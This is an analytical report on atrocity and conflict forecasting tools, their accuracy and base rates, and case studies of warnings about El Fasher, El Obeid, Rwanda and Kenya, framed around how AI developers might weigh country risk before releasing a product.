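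The index ranks countries by their risk of electoral violence, while the Early Warning Project ranks them by their risk of mass killing. Ethiopia is the only country in the top 15 of both, partly because the index considers only countries with an election due, and partly because electoral violence can be far less severe than mass killing. *Forecasting electoral violence* (Randahl, Leis and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate model for severity, which rates elections on a scale from no violence to severe violence.

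A second ranking from the foundation covers how social media and digital technology may add to electoral tensions, which is closer to an AI developer's concerns than anything in VIEWS. But its ten most vulnerable elections are all in the overall top 15, so its top ten adds no new countries. A developer would learn more by looking at why a particular election scored badly.

Large language models might eventually improve on all of these systems. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed the research, interviewed British and American officials, and found that no AI system could yet reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. AI models have improved so much since April 2025, when they reported this, that the finding may no longer hold.

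The obstacles Balakrishnan and colleagues identified may last longer. Data on conflict are scarce and inconsistent, and much depends on individual decisions, such as that of the fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring. A more capable model would still have few past genocides to learn from. They saw more promise in using AI to track risk indicators across many sources and to work out what might happen after a sudden shock. A developer could use its own model for this, but should test the forecasts on events that happened after the model's training data end. Otherwise the model may do well only because its training data included the outcomes.

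### How an analyst uses the UN checklist

The best-known checklist is the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes, which the UN's office for genocide prevention published in 2014 to replace a more limited version from 2009. It has 14 risk factors, each with a list of specific indicators. Eight are common to genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The other six each apply to only one of these crimes. For example, signs of an intent to destroy a protected group are a risk factor for genocide. UN investigators used the Framework in Myanmar in 2018 and in Burundi in 2021. The US government has had its own guide, the US Atrocity Risk Assessment Framework, since 2022.

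Three of the common factors show how the method works. In a hypothetical country, the president comes from one ethnic group and expects to lose next year's election to a party supported by another.

Factor 4 concerns motives and incentives. Its indicators include political motives (4.1), economic interests (4.2) and the politicisation of past grievances (4.8). The analyst finds that the president's allies own most of the country's gold mines and would probably lose them under a new government. Ministers have also started giving speeches about a massacre that the rival group committed decades ago. The government therefore has a motive, but many leaders with similar motives never order a killing.

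Factor 5 covers the capacity to commit atrocities, including personnel, weapons, training and money, as well as less tangible things such as a culture of obedience. Indicator 5.3 covers the ability to recruit and mobilise supporters. The army in this country is divided and might refuse to attack civilians, but the ruling party's youth wing has thousands of members, its own trucks and an income from the mines. The analyst concludes that the party could organise attacks in the capital and the mining towns, though probably not nationwide.

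Factor 7 covers enabling circumstances and preparation. Its 14 indicators include changes in the law, arms purchases, the strengthening of the security apparatus (7.3), growing rights violations and inflammatory propaganda. The analyst learns that parliament has passed an emergency law, that the youth wing has received rifles, and that a pro-government radio station has begun comparing the rival group to vermin. These signs can change within weeks, so the analyst keeps checking them as the election approaches.

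The analyst finishes with a written judgement about who might attack whom, where, when and with what, which none of the statistical forecasts provides. The Framework also lets the analyst consider some things the Early Warning Project's scores leave out, including propaganda and, under factor 4, the motives of actors outside the country's borders.

An analyst's checklist doesn't produce a probability, which is a serious weakness because nobody can score it as they would score VIEWS. Two careful analysts may also reach different conclusions from the same facts, and with so many indicators, an analyst who expects trouble can find some evidence of it in almost any unstable country. Choosing the countries from a statistical watch list before applying the checklist limits the damage from an analyst's hunches about where to look.

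### The case for adding technology to the Framework

In their Stimson Center paper, D'Alessandra and Gildea thought the Framework's neglect of technology mattered least in its treatment of motives. People's basic reasons for committing atrocities have probably not changed, although unequal access to the internet and other technology could deepen the grievances that factor 4 covers.

D'Alessandra and Gildea's clearest finding is that factor 5 does not mention the capacity to track and target victims. An analyst who followed it closely would count a government's soldiers, guns and money, but could leave out the system those soldiers use to find out where people live. They point to China's surveillance of the Uyghurs and to Myanmar, where surveillance technology helped the military find its victims. They also want indicator 5.3 to reflect how technology makes it easier to organise, and cite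 research linking mobile phone coverage in Africa to political violence.

For factor 7, they suggest that analysts consider surveillance systems as part of the strengthening of the security apparatus. They don't see a technology's presence as a sign of risk in itself, so they would have analysts check whether institutional safeguards exist before and after a system is installed. This is a better test than counting cameras, because a police force that buys facial recognition under the supervision of independent courts poses a different risk from one that answers only to the president.

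The fuller Stimson Center text also treats deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) as a possible way to prepare for atrocities. A fabricated declaration of war or a fake video of an ethnic attack could help perpetrators mobilise supporters quickly. In 2022 this argument was mostly speculative and had less evidence behind it than the argument about surveillance.

D'Alessandra and Gildea also want a section on detection that tells analysts how they could measure each indicator. Analysts might monitor arms imports, spending on surveillance systems, or dehumanising speech by officials. D'Alessandra and Gildea warn that false alarms could inflame tensions between groups.

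It is unclear whether the UN has taken up these proposals. A developer needn't wait for a new edition, because an assessor can add the missing questions under factors 5 and 7. The answers would be more useful to an AI company than to most other readers of the Framework, since it can compare the capacities a potential perpetrator lacks with those the company's product would supply.

The table sets out what each tool offers and a release question that it could help to answer.

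| Tool | Time horizon | Unit | Output | Release question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | 1 to 36 months | Country, or 55 km square in Africa and the Middle East | Expected battle deaths and the probability of passing a threshold | Has fighting worsened enough since the last review to reconsider the launch? |
| ACLED's CAST | Six four-week periods | Country | Number of violent political events | Are the next few weeks a bad time to launch? |
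| Electoral Vulnerability Index | Up to two years | National election | Ranking by risk of violence | Should a feature such as voice cloning wait until after the vote? |
| UN Framework | Not fixed | Country or situation | Written judgement on motives, capacity and preparation | Who might misuse the system, and against whom? |

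## How accurate the forecasts are and what a high rank tells a decision-maker

A forecaster can fail to flag a country where mass killing later begins, or flag one where it doesn't. Published accuracy figures usually describe only one of these errors, so the same list of high-risk countries can look impressive or nearly useless depending on which figure a reader sees.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

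Goldsmith and Butcher counted both kinds of error in the Atrocity Forecasting Project's list of the 15 countries most at risk in 2011–15, which the project drew from 142 countries it had scored using data up to 2010. They compared the list with three records of what happened. The first was the public warnings of the UN's special advisers on genocide and the responsibility to protect. The second was the ratings of Genocide Watch, a campaign group, where Goldsmith and Butcher counted a country's move up to the "extermination" stage as an onset. The third was the case list of the Political Instability Task Force (PITF), a research group funded by the US government that uses Harff's definition.

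The table shows the result for Genocide Watch's ratings.

| | Onset in 2011–15 | No onset |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 listed countries | 4 | 11 |
| The other 127 countries | 5 | 122 |

The list included 4 of the 9 onsets, a true-positive rate of 44%. It left out 122 of the 133 countries without an onset, a true-negative rate of 92%. Four of the 15 listed countries had an onset, a precision of 27%.

The 92% is the least informative of these figures, even though it sounds the best. Fifteen countries drawn at random would leave out about 89% of the countries without an onset, simply because the list is short. They would include only about 11% of the onsets, so the 44% is about four times what chance would produce.

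A fourth measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), uses the scores of all 142 countries. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the share of countries without an onset that the list flags, for every possible length of list. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen country with an onset had a higher score than a randomly chosen country without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A ranking with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms, because AUC does not depend on how rare onsets are.

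Across the three records, the true-positive rate ranged from 33% to 50%, the true-negative rate from 90% to 92%, and the AUC from 0.81 to 0.96. The highest true-positive rate and AUC both come from PITF's record, which has only two onsets in the five years. The Central African Republic was on the list and Iraq wasn't, so the rate was 50%, and a different result for one country would have made it 100% or zero. The lowest true-positive rate, 33% for UN warnings, looks slightly too low. Burundi was ninth on the list and received a UN warning in 2015, but the tally behind that figure omits it. With Burundi included, the list had five of the 13 countries that the UN warned about, or 38%.

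The three records also differ on what happened, and only Iraq appears in all of them. Syria counts as a hit under the UN's warnings and Genocide Watch's ratings, but as a false alarm under PITF's data, because PITF recorded no onset there in those years.

The Central African Republic's ranking is the best evidence that such a list can tell people something new. The project ranked the country first using data that ended more than two years before the coup of March 2013, while the International Crisis Group, whose analysts follow countries closely, began to signal serious concern only after the coup. The rankings of Libya and Syria are weaker evidence because the project published the list in August 2012, after large-scale violence had already occurred in both countries, so events outside the data could have influenced the forecasters.

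Myanmar fell from sixth place to outside the top 15 on the next list, for 2016–20, but in 2017 its army killed thousands of Rohingya.

### What a place in the top 30 means

Like the VIEWS team, the Early Warning Project fits its model to one period and tests the forecasts on later years. In those tests, about two-thirds of the countries that had a new mass killing in a given year ranked in the top 30.

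That figure is a true-positive rate. A developer looking at a listed country needs the precision, which can be worked out from the base rate. About 1.4% of countries have a new mass killing in an average year, or 2.35 of the 168 that the project ranks. If the top 30 includes two thirds of these onsets, it has about 1.57 a year, and the other 138 countries share the remaining 0.78:

$$P(\text{onset} \mid \text{listed}) = \frac{1.57}{30} \approx 5.2\% \qquad P(\text{onset} \mid \text{not listed}) = \frac{0.78}{138} \approx 0.6\%$$

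A listed country is about nine times as likely as an unlisted one to have a new mass killing in a given year, but about 19 in 20 listings are not followed by one that year.

The low precision is mostly due to how rare mass killings are. Even a perfect list of 30 countries, with every onset on it, would have a precision of only 7.8%, because there are so few onsets to find. The general relationship is:

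$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{true-positive rate} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{share of countries listed}}$$

A shorter list would have higher precision but would miss more onsets. *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling* (Ulfelder 2011) shows that even a very accurate model would raise many false alarms. Ulfelder imagined 150 countries with five civil wars starting each year, and a model that classified 80% of both the war and the non-war countries correctly. It would flag 33 countries, and only four of them would have a war. With 95% accuracy, which he did not expect to see in his lifetime, it would flag 12 countries, and seven would be false alarms. Mass killings are rarer than the civil wars in his example, so a model of mass killing with 95% accuracy would flag 10 or 11 of the 168 countries a year, and about four in five of those would be false alarms.

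Some countries counted as false alarms are far from peaceful. If armed groups massacred 900 people in a listed country, it would fall short of the Early Warning Project's threshold and count as a false alarm, just like a country where nobody died. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, criticises yes-or-no targets for this reason in an essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022). If forecasters predicted the number of deaths instead, they could measure how far off they were.

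The one-year figure also understates the risk a developer should consider, because people may use a product for years after its release. If a country stayed on the list for five years with a 5.2% risk each year, the chance of at least one new mass killing would be about 23%. That is probably too high for a typical listed country, because much of the risk is concentrated in the few countries at the top, but it is a better guide to a long-term commitment than the one-year figure.

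The project's percentages deserve less trust than its ranking. The two-in-three test covers only the order of the countries. In the 2024–25 edition, the average estimate was 1.6% over two years, but a yearly base rate of 1.4% implies about 2.8% over two years. Either the forecasters' data indicated a calmer period than usual, or the estimates are too low.

### What Hazlett found in Harff's model

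Forecasts for countries already in crisis have much higher precision, because genocide is much more common there. This partly explains why Harff's model looks so accurate. Hazlett re-examined the model in 2011 and found it unclear what its probabilities referred to.

For crises that led to genocide, Harff used data from the year before the killing began. For the others, she used a single year near the start of the crisis. She therefore never tested whether the model could distinguish the year before a genocide from an earlier, less dangerous year of the same crisis. Her sample also overrepresented genocide, which followed in 28% of her cases but in less than 3.5% of all the years that countries spent in crisis. Her results, including the 90% she gave for a country with all six risk conditions, are therefore not probabilities for the coming year, and anyone who read them that way would predict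 about eight times too many genocides.

Hazlett corrected this by using data from the year before each crisis began, so that the model estimated the chance of genocide at any point during the crisis. After this change, two of Harff's six conditions, an earlier genocide and a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, no longer improved the forecast. He also found that she had misreported two odds ratios, giving 3.50 instead of 3.40 for autocracy and 1.70 instead of 1.05 for political upheaval.

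The corrected model still did well. It identified 82% of the genocides, and 55% of its alarms were correct. When Hazlett repeatedly fitted it to most of the crises and tested it on the rest, those figures fell only to 73% and 54%. (He calls the second figure "specificity", a word that most forecasters use for the true-negative rate.)

Predicting whether genocide would begin in the next year was much harder. Hazlett's separate model for this identified 56% of onsets, but only 14 of its 67 alarms were correct. Eight of the false alarms were for Iraq, which the model flagged repeatedly during the 1980s before a genocide began there in 1988. Whether those eight should count as errors or as early warnings depends on how a decision-maker would have used them.

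The table puts these results beside the others. The base rate is the share of cases in which an onset occurred.

| Forecast | Base rate | True-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Harff model, genocide at any point in a crisis | 27% | 82% | 55% |
| Hazlett's next-year model, countries in crisis | under 3.5% | 56% | 21% |
| Atrocity Forecasting Project, 2011–15, Genocide Watch's record | 6% | 44% | 27% |
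| Atrocity Forecasting Project, 2011–15, PITF's record | 1.4% | 50% | 7% |
| Early Warning Project top 30, one year | 1.4% | 67% | 5% |

The forecasts in the table cover different events and periods, so they can't be ranked from best to worst. Precision is highest for the forecast with the highest base rate and lowest for the one with the lowest. A developer who hears that over half of a model's alarms are correct should ask which countries the forecasters included, because that choice affects the base rate.

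### A closer look or a ban

Whether 5% is high enough to act on depends on how burdensome the action is. If a developer spent a few extra days studying each of the top 30 countries before a release, about 28 of them would have no new mass killing that year. Provided the reviews lead to something useful, that is little extra work for a closer look at the one or two countries where killing does begin.

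Withholding the AI system from every country in the Early Warning Project's top 30 for 2025–26 would affect roughly 60% of the world's population. The list includes India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Russia, partly because a larger population raises a country's estimated risk in the model. A ban would do nothing about the third of onsets that happen in other countries, and in the 30 it would remove only whatever risk the system itself would have added.

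Ulfelder similarly argued that even an imprecise forecast is worth using for governments if prevention is fairly cheap and sometimes works, or if waiting for a crisis is very costly. He added that a forecast can be useful even when nobody intends to intervene, because it may prompt people to plan for an event they had thought unlikely. For example, an AI company could prepare stricter safeguards for a listed country without switching them on.

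He also asked what decision-makers would use instead. Philip Tetlock's research on political predictions had found that experts' judgement was unreliable and that even simple statistical models usually did better. A developer that ignored the lists would probably rely on its staff's impressions of which countries are dangerous.

### Places that are already violent

Much of the forecasters' success may come from identifying countries that everyone already worries about. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven the following year. But long wars tend to stay deadly, so someone who copied the previous year's ten deadliest countries would also get many right, and the counts alone don't show how much VIEWS improves on that list.

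The Early Warning Project's ranking has a similar problem. Seven of its top 15 countries for 2024–25 already had a mass killing in progress, and the two-in-three figure includes further episodes in such countries as well as first outbreaks elsewhere. The rate for first outbreaks alone is probably lower. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, identify the low baseline risk in peaceful countries as a key difficulty in using forecasts to prevent conflict.

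The most detailed evidence comes from a study of much smaller-scale violence. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019) studied Colombia and Indonesia, which they chose because the two countries have some of the best local data in the developing world. They assembled hundreds of possible predictors and a long record of violence for each district or municipality, then trained several machine learning models on six to 14 years of data to forecast violence in the following year.

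The models were good at identifying "hot spots", which the researchers defined as places with at least five violent incidents in a year. They were poor at predicting when violence would newly break out or escalate. The most useful predictors were things that hardly change, such as rugged terrain in Colombia and religious and ethnic diversity in Indonesia. Adding elections, natural disasters and swings in commodity prices barely helped, although other research has linked such shocks to violence.

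Blattman and colleagues offer two interpretations. Outbreaks may depend largely on chance and local accidents, in which case no amount of data will make them predictable. Or the records may still be too short for a model to learn how shocks lead to violence. The second interpretation has some support, because data on shocks improved the predictions when the researchers trained the models on some places and tested them on others over the same years.

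A forecaster can identify more outbreaks by accepting more false alarms. In *Predicting Local Violence*, Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014) forecast violence in 242 Liberian communities for 2012 before collecting that year's data, which is a stricter test than most. The model identified up to 88% of the violence, but its overall accuracy was 33% to 50% because it flagged many communities that stayed calm.

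Newspaper text, which conflictforecast.org relies on, may help forecast first outbreaks. In related work, Mueller and Rauh used the topics of 3.8 million articles to predict conflict and concluded that forecasting the hard cases was possible. Some topics were associated with a lower risk of conflict, and these mattered more for predicting the hard cases.

Mueller and Rauh also argue that a forecast can be valuable without being precise. The 2022 version of *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* compares the costs of conflict and intervention in a simple model and estimates that acting early would save more than $1 trillion, even if the interventions were relatively ineffective. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what wars and interventions cost. It supports preventing wars but provides little evidence about whether withholding a chatbot would prevent them.

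Mollie Zapata, then a research manager at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, conceded that the countries at the very top of the Early Warning Project's list are rarely surprising, but said that the list can draw needed attention to the next tier. Developers are also likely to get the most from that tier, since they hardly need a model to know that Afghanistan is dangerous but may not have thought about Guinea, Cambodia or Tajikistan, which are all in the current top 30.

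### Knowing when to look again

As Woocher noted, timing is harder to forecast than long-term risk. This was one reason the Early Warning Project changed from one-year to two-year forecasts in 2018.

Few mass killings began outside the countries that the Political Instability Task Force (PITF) models rated as high-risk, but countries stayed in that group for years and most of the warnings were false alarms. Many PITF members thought their models were close to the limit of their accuracy. In *Triggers for Mass Killing*, a report for PITF, Valentino (2016) looked for events that could help narrow down when a mass killing would begin.

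He examined all 32 state-led mass killings that had begun since 1990 and looked for the event that most directly prompted each one. It was a large protest, strike or riot against the government in a quarter of the cases, and a coup attempt or a rebel group's first major attack in another quarter. New leaders taking power and the rise of opposition movements accounted for ten more. Lost elections were never the most direct trigger, although they sometimes led to one. In Ivory Coast, Laurent Gbagbo refused to leave office after losing the 2010 election, and the killing followed the protests against him.

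A developer could not use these triggers alone as warnings. Valentino studied mainly countries where a mass killing followed, with only ten other country-years for comparison, so his cases can't show how often a large protest in a high-risk country ends without a mass killing. Some mass killings also have no obvious trigger. The one in Kosovo began after rebel attacks on Serbian police in March 1998, but those attacks were not clearly worse than earlier ones. Still, a coup or a first rebel attack in a country already on the list would be a sensible reason to repeat a review.

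### Countries that observers can't reach

Forecasts depend on someone recording what happens. In the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *When Early Warning Is Built on Uncertain Data*, a graduate trainee who worked on early-warning maps for South Sudan explains that records of attacks often come from insecure places that few people can visit, and that some arrive without any explanation of their codes. Areas with good reporting networks can look more violent than remote areas where nobody records attacks. A model trained on such records may predict where violence is reported instead of where people are in danger.

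The same problem affects comparisons between countries. The Early Warning Project warns that its data may not fully reflect conditions in Afghanistan, Ethiopia or North Korea, among other places. North Korea is not in the 2025–26 top 30, which could reflect a low risk of a new mass killing or how little outsiders can find out about the country.

Missing records can distort the accuracy figures too. If nobody documents a massacre, a forecast of no onset appears correct. The figures also depend on researchers' judgements about which events to count, and Goldsmith and Butcher complain that it is often unclear why a case list includes some events and omits others. They suggest a severity scale, which would at least show how close each case was to the threshold.

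A low rank is less reassuring to a developer in a closed country than in one with a free press and independent monitors. If a government keeps observers out, an assessor needs other evidence, such as interviews with refugees or satellite images of burned villages, before relying on a low rank.

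## What happened when warnings of atrocities were given

For a warning to succeed, someone has to see the danger, the message has to reach a person who could do something about it, that person has to believe it, and someone has to act. Each step depends on the one before, so the chance that a coming atrocity leads to action is a product:

$$P(\text{action}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{arrives} \mid \text{seen}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{arrives}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{believed})$$

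Suppose forecasters predict two-thirds of atrocities and 80% of their warnings reach decision-makers, who believe 80% of those and act on one in ten of the warnings they believe. Decision-makers would then respond to about 4% of atrocities. A better model that predicted 90% of atrocities would raise that figure to just under 6%, while persuading decision-makers to act on half of the warnings they believe would raise it to 21%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but in the best-documented cases someone saw the danger and the warning reached decision-makers, and most of the problems lay in whether they believed it and acted on it.

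### The warnings about El Fasher

El Fasher is the capital of North Darfur, in western Sudan. Many people fled to the city when war broke out in April 2023 between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. The Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health followed the war through satellite images and open sources, at first with money from the US State Department. Three years later, the lab's director told British MPs about the warnings it had given.

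The lab had documented RSF killings of Masalit civilians in West Darfur, and the pattern of burned villages suggested that the attackers were heading for El Fasher. According to *Written Testimony* (Raymond, 2026), by July 2023 the lab thought a full-scale attack on the city and the camps around it was likely, putting as many as 1.5 million people at risk. Its forecast was far more specific than any country ranking. The lab expected the RSF to target the Fur and Zaghawa, doubted that the army's garrison could or would stop the attack, and thought it could come as early as the next dry season.

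The warning also reached policymakers. That same month the lab briefed members of the UN Security Council, and British diplomats asked Raymond what might prevent a massacre. He suggested moving a UN rapid reaction brigade from South Sudan within four months, before the roads dried out, but admitted that the Council was unlikely to do it. The lab later briefed British officials more than two dozen times. In January 2024 it turned down further State Department money so that it could issue warnings independently. That spring the RSF burned the farming villages that fed the city and began a siege that lasted more than 18 months. The lab published nearly 70 reports during the siege.

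The lab was less accurate about timing. It judged an assault imminent in November 2023, almost two years before the city fell. Officials at the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), Britain's foreign ministry, then told the lab to warn them only once, when it was sure the city was falling. Raymond described this instruction at a hearing recorded in the International Development Committee's *UK response to atrocity and conflict prevention* (2026). Kate Ferguson, who runs the charity Protection Approaches, remembered being told not to "cry wolf". The officials' worry about false alarms was reasonable, but their rule meant waiting until the timing was certain, when few options remain.

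The lab gave that final warning on 26 September 2025. It also drafted a cable for a British diplomat at the UN to send to London, though Raymond doesn't know whether the diplomat sent it. The RSF took the city a month later and carried out mass killings of civilians that UN investigators said bore the "hallmarks of genocide".

One episode suggests that outside pressure could have helped. In June 2024 the Security Council passed a British-drafted resolution on El Fasher, resolution 2736. Raymond told the International Development Committee that the lab's satellite images showed RSF vehicles stopping while tens of thousands of people, perhaps over 100,000, fled the city. A confidential source told the lab that the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which Raymond called the RSF's main military backer, had ordered the halt. The attack resumed once it became clear that nobody would enforce the resolution.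 The claim about the order depends on an unnamed source, but the pause is some evidence that the killing was not inevitable.

### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of about ten. The table draws on UN News (2026), Arab Center Washington DC's *How to Fail at Preventing Atrocities*, Raymond's testimony and his DW interview.

| Source | Estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
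| UN human rights office, in UN News | More than 6,000 killed | First three days |
| Arab Center Washington DC | Up to 10,000 killed, and 40,000 people unaccounted for | Killings over 48 hours; missing as of March 2026 |
| Raymond | As many as 60,000 killed | October and November 2025, without deaths from hunger or disease |
| Raymond, in DW | Around 70,000 dead or missing | Not specified |

The UN figure is best read as a minimum. It comes from interviews with 140 victims and witnesses, and OPB's *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026) notes that it excludes at least 460 people killed at a hospital. The UN called the true toll "undoubtedly significantly higher".

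The higher figures involve more inference. The Yale lab counted about 150 piles that looked like human bodies, but it cautioned in its December 2025 report, quoted in JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025), that this evidence could not be used to estimate the number of deaths. The later figure of 60,000 also draws on UN data, Sudanese journalists and sources on the ground. UCDP's estimate for attacks on civilians across Sudan that year is similar, though it may rely on some of the same reports. The RSF spent months burning and burying corpses, so there may never be a full count. Even the lowest estimate is six times the Early Warning Project's threshold for a mass killing.

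### Why so little was done

Raymond blames politicians. He told the International Development Committee that Britain, under both Conservative and Labour governments, put its relationship with the UAE above the people of El Fasher. He said that in May 2024 he showed officials data on phones that had travelled from RSF bases to Abu Dhabi, and that they asked him to publish it, saying the government was under pressure from the UAE and could not easily make the accusation itself. He also said that he warned the foreign secretary's staff about Zamzam, a camp near El Fasher, and that Britain issued no statement before the camp fell in April 2025, while London was hosting a conference on Sudan. Newspapers including *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* have reported that the UAE arms the RSF. The UAE denies backing the group. Gavin acknowledges this denial in *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)*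 but considers the evidence ample.

Ferguson largely agreed with Raymond but gave more weight to the ministry's role. The ministry had no strategy for atrocity prevention and no rule for how much evidence required action, so officials could hesitate without consequence. When a crisis approached, they usually asked for more evidence.

The UK's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), found something similar in a narrower decision. According to ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan*, officials drew up four options in 2024 for protecting civilians:

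- an international protection mechanism
- protection led by local people
- work on accountability and with armed groups
- more protection through humanitarian aid

They chose the last option, which ICAI called the least ambitious, and gave an extra £10 million to the International Committee of the Red Cross for protection and other work. Staff saw the value of the local option but said the country team was too stretched to run it.

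The UK government rejected the finding. In its reply to the *Independent Commission for Aid Impact's review of UK aid to Sudan* (2025), it pointed to its leading role in setting up the UN investigation and to £1.5 million for verifying attacks on civilians. Both are useful, but they mostly document atrocities rather than stop them. The government also planned new protection programmes, and six months after its review the Commission found that Britain had taken up more of the 2024 options.

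Baroness Chapman, the minister for Africa, told the International Development Committee that she doubted public criticism of the UAE would have worked. She said about 12 countries were interfering in Sudan, and Britain could lose its influence over them by shaming one. She also did not believe that ministers had ever been offered a set of options on Sudan and rejected the most ambitious. She took the Africa post only in September 2025, so she could not speak from experience about the 2024 decision. If she is right, the warning reached the ministry, but neither it nor the choice of how to respond reached a minister.

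These explanations are compatible. Few of the people involved seem to have doubted that El Fasher was in danger. They disagreed about what Britain could achieve and what it should risk, and better satellite images would not have settled that disagreement.

### El Obeid since June 2026

A second case is El Obeid, a city of about half a million people in central Sudan. In June 2026 the UN, the United States, several European governments and human rights groups warned that the RSF might commit atrocities there. Arab News' *Fears grow for civilians as paramilitary group closes in* (2026) reported that a spokesman for the UN secretary-general had said the horrors of El Fasher must not be repeated. An FCDO director told MPs that this time early warning had led to specific instructions to embassies and to talks with Egypt and the UAE.

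The Yale lab was more cautious than the governments. According to Arab Center Washington DC, at the end of June the lab did not see conditions like those before the El Fasher massacre and could not verify a troop build-up consistent with an imminent attack. El Obeid also lacks El Fasher's history of genocide and its sharp ethnic divisions over land.

People were already dying in the siege, however. The UN verified that 15 drone strikes killed at least 45 civilians in and around the city in three weeks of June (allAfrica, 2026, *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators*). On 6 July the UN Human Rights Council ordered an investigation, after a debate that Britain requested. Later that month the army captured a nearby town and secured a supply route (Hendawi, 2026, *Sudan's army seizes town in Kordofan, easing pressure on besieged Al Obeid*), but the city was still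 under siege in August. By 25 November the RSF was making small gains in the south-east of the country and the army was advancing slowly in the west (Hendawi, 2026, *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin*). There seem to be no reports that the RSF has taken El Obeid.

The army's advance explains the outcome at least as well as the warnings do, and the Yale lab had doubted that an attack was imminent. Most of the known response consisted of statements, meetings and investigations. UK Parliament's *Sudan* (2026) records a government answer from November that lists the July debate, the renewal of the UN investigation and a joint statement with 31 partners. Arab Center Washington DC also suggests that attention to El Obeid may have given the RSF cover to burn villages in the Zaghawa homeland in North Darfur.

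### Rwanda in 1994 and Kenya in 2013

Rwanda is the classic example of a failed warning. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, cabled New York about an informant whose superiors had told him to register all the Tutsi in the capital. The informant suspected the purpose was to exterminate them, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. Dallaire planned to seize hidden weapons, but UN officials forbade it because they thought it exceeded his mandate. They told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president, whose allies were involved.

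The officials did not pass the cable to the Security Council, so the warning never properly reached the people who could have changed the mandate. Even if the Council had known of the danger, that alone would probably not have been enough. On 21 April, even after two weeks of genocide and with radio stations urging people to kill, the Council voted to cut the force to about 270.

Raymond told the International Development Committee that the United States responded to Rwanda with reforms that Britain should copy. The reforms included a formal atrocity alert, a way for junior diplomats to send warnings outside the chain of command, a senior ambassador for war crimes, and manuals for responding to mass killing. "Passion is no substitute for protocol," he said. But his lab had warned about El Fasher through official US channels before it approached Britain, and the reforms did not save the city.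 Procedures can ensure that a senior person considers a warning, but that person can still decide to do nothing.

Kenya's 2013 election is often counted as a success for violence prevention. After the disputed election of December 2007, more than 1,000 people died in ethnic violence and hundreds of thousands fled their homes. Before the next vote, Kenya adopted a new constitution and reformed its courts and electoral commission. Local peace committees, foreign donors and text-message reporting schemes also tried to stop violence early. The vote in March 2013 was largely peaceful.

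Politics may explain the calm during the 2013 election better than prevention efforts do. Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whose ethnic communities had fought each other in 2007–08, ran on the same ticket. Both faced charges at the International Criminal Court over the earlier violence, which gave them a shared interest in winning and a reason to avoid more bloodshed. If the charges helped bring the two men together, outside pressure did contribute to the calm, but not in the way it was intended to.

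A single calm outcome can rarely prove that a warning worked, because even a high-risk country will probably stay calm in any one year, whether or not anyone heeds the forecast. Describing British efforts to head off a war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, Chapman said that war now looked less imminent but that she could never claim it had been prevented. Stronger evidence would require many similar cases, some with a response and some without.

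### Persuading people, or agreeing in advance

In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto examine why policymakers accept some warnings and disregard others. They challenge the common view that leaders simply lack the will to listen, arguing that persuasion also depends on the type of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the person warning and the person warned. They also caution against hindsight, because a warning that looks obvious after a massacre may have been one of many vague and contradictory messages at the time.

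The failure to act on warnings about El Fasher is hard to blame on poor communication. The lab named the likely attackers and victims, proposed specific responses and had a working relationship with officials who took it seriously. Persuasion seems to have mattered less there than the drawbacks of acting.

Humanitarian agencies use "anticipatory action" to depend less on persuasion. Before a disaster, an agency agrees on a forecast threshold, the money it will release when the forecast crosses that threshold, and what it will spend the money on. This moves the argument about whether to act to a time when nobody is under pressure and delay does little harm.

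In July 2020, when flood forecasts for Bangladesh crossed the agreed threshold, a UN emergency fund released about $5 million, and the World Food Programme sent roughly $53 each to some 23,000 households, mostly before the flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. Those that received it were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were still eating better and had lost fewer assets.

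This shows that the method can work, but floods suit it unusually well. Forecasters can predict them days ahead with some confidence, cash is useful even to people the flood doesn't reach, and the threshold for releasing it doesn't affect the flood. An armed group, however, might time its attack to avoid triggering a response, and a government might object to being named in a forecast. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the cash would be a measure that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as extra monitoring or stricter safeguards for a few weeks.

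### Cuts to the organisations that give warnings

Outside users of forecasts depend on public bodies and charities to collect the data, and many of these organisations lost money or staff in 2025 and 2026. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network went offline for months after the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025. The State Department's reorganisation that year abolished the bureau that had funded the Yale lab's early work on Sudan, along with the war crimes office that Raymond recommended to Britain. The US government also stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys, a main source of infant mortality figures for many poor countries, although other donors rescued some of the surveys. The Early Warning Project uses infant mortality as one of its predictors, so the cuts could eventually affect its rankings.

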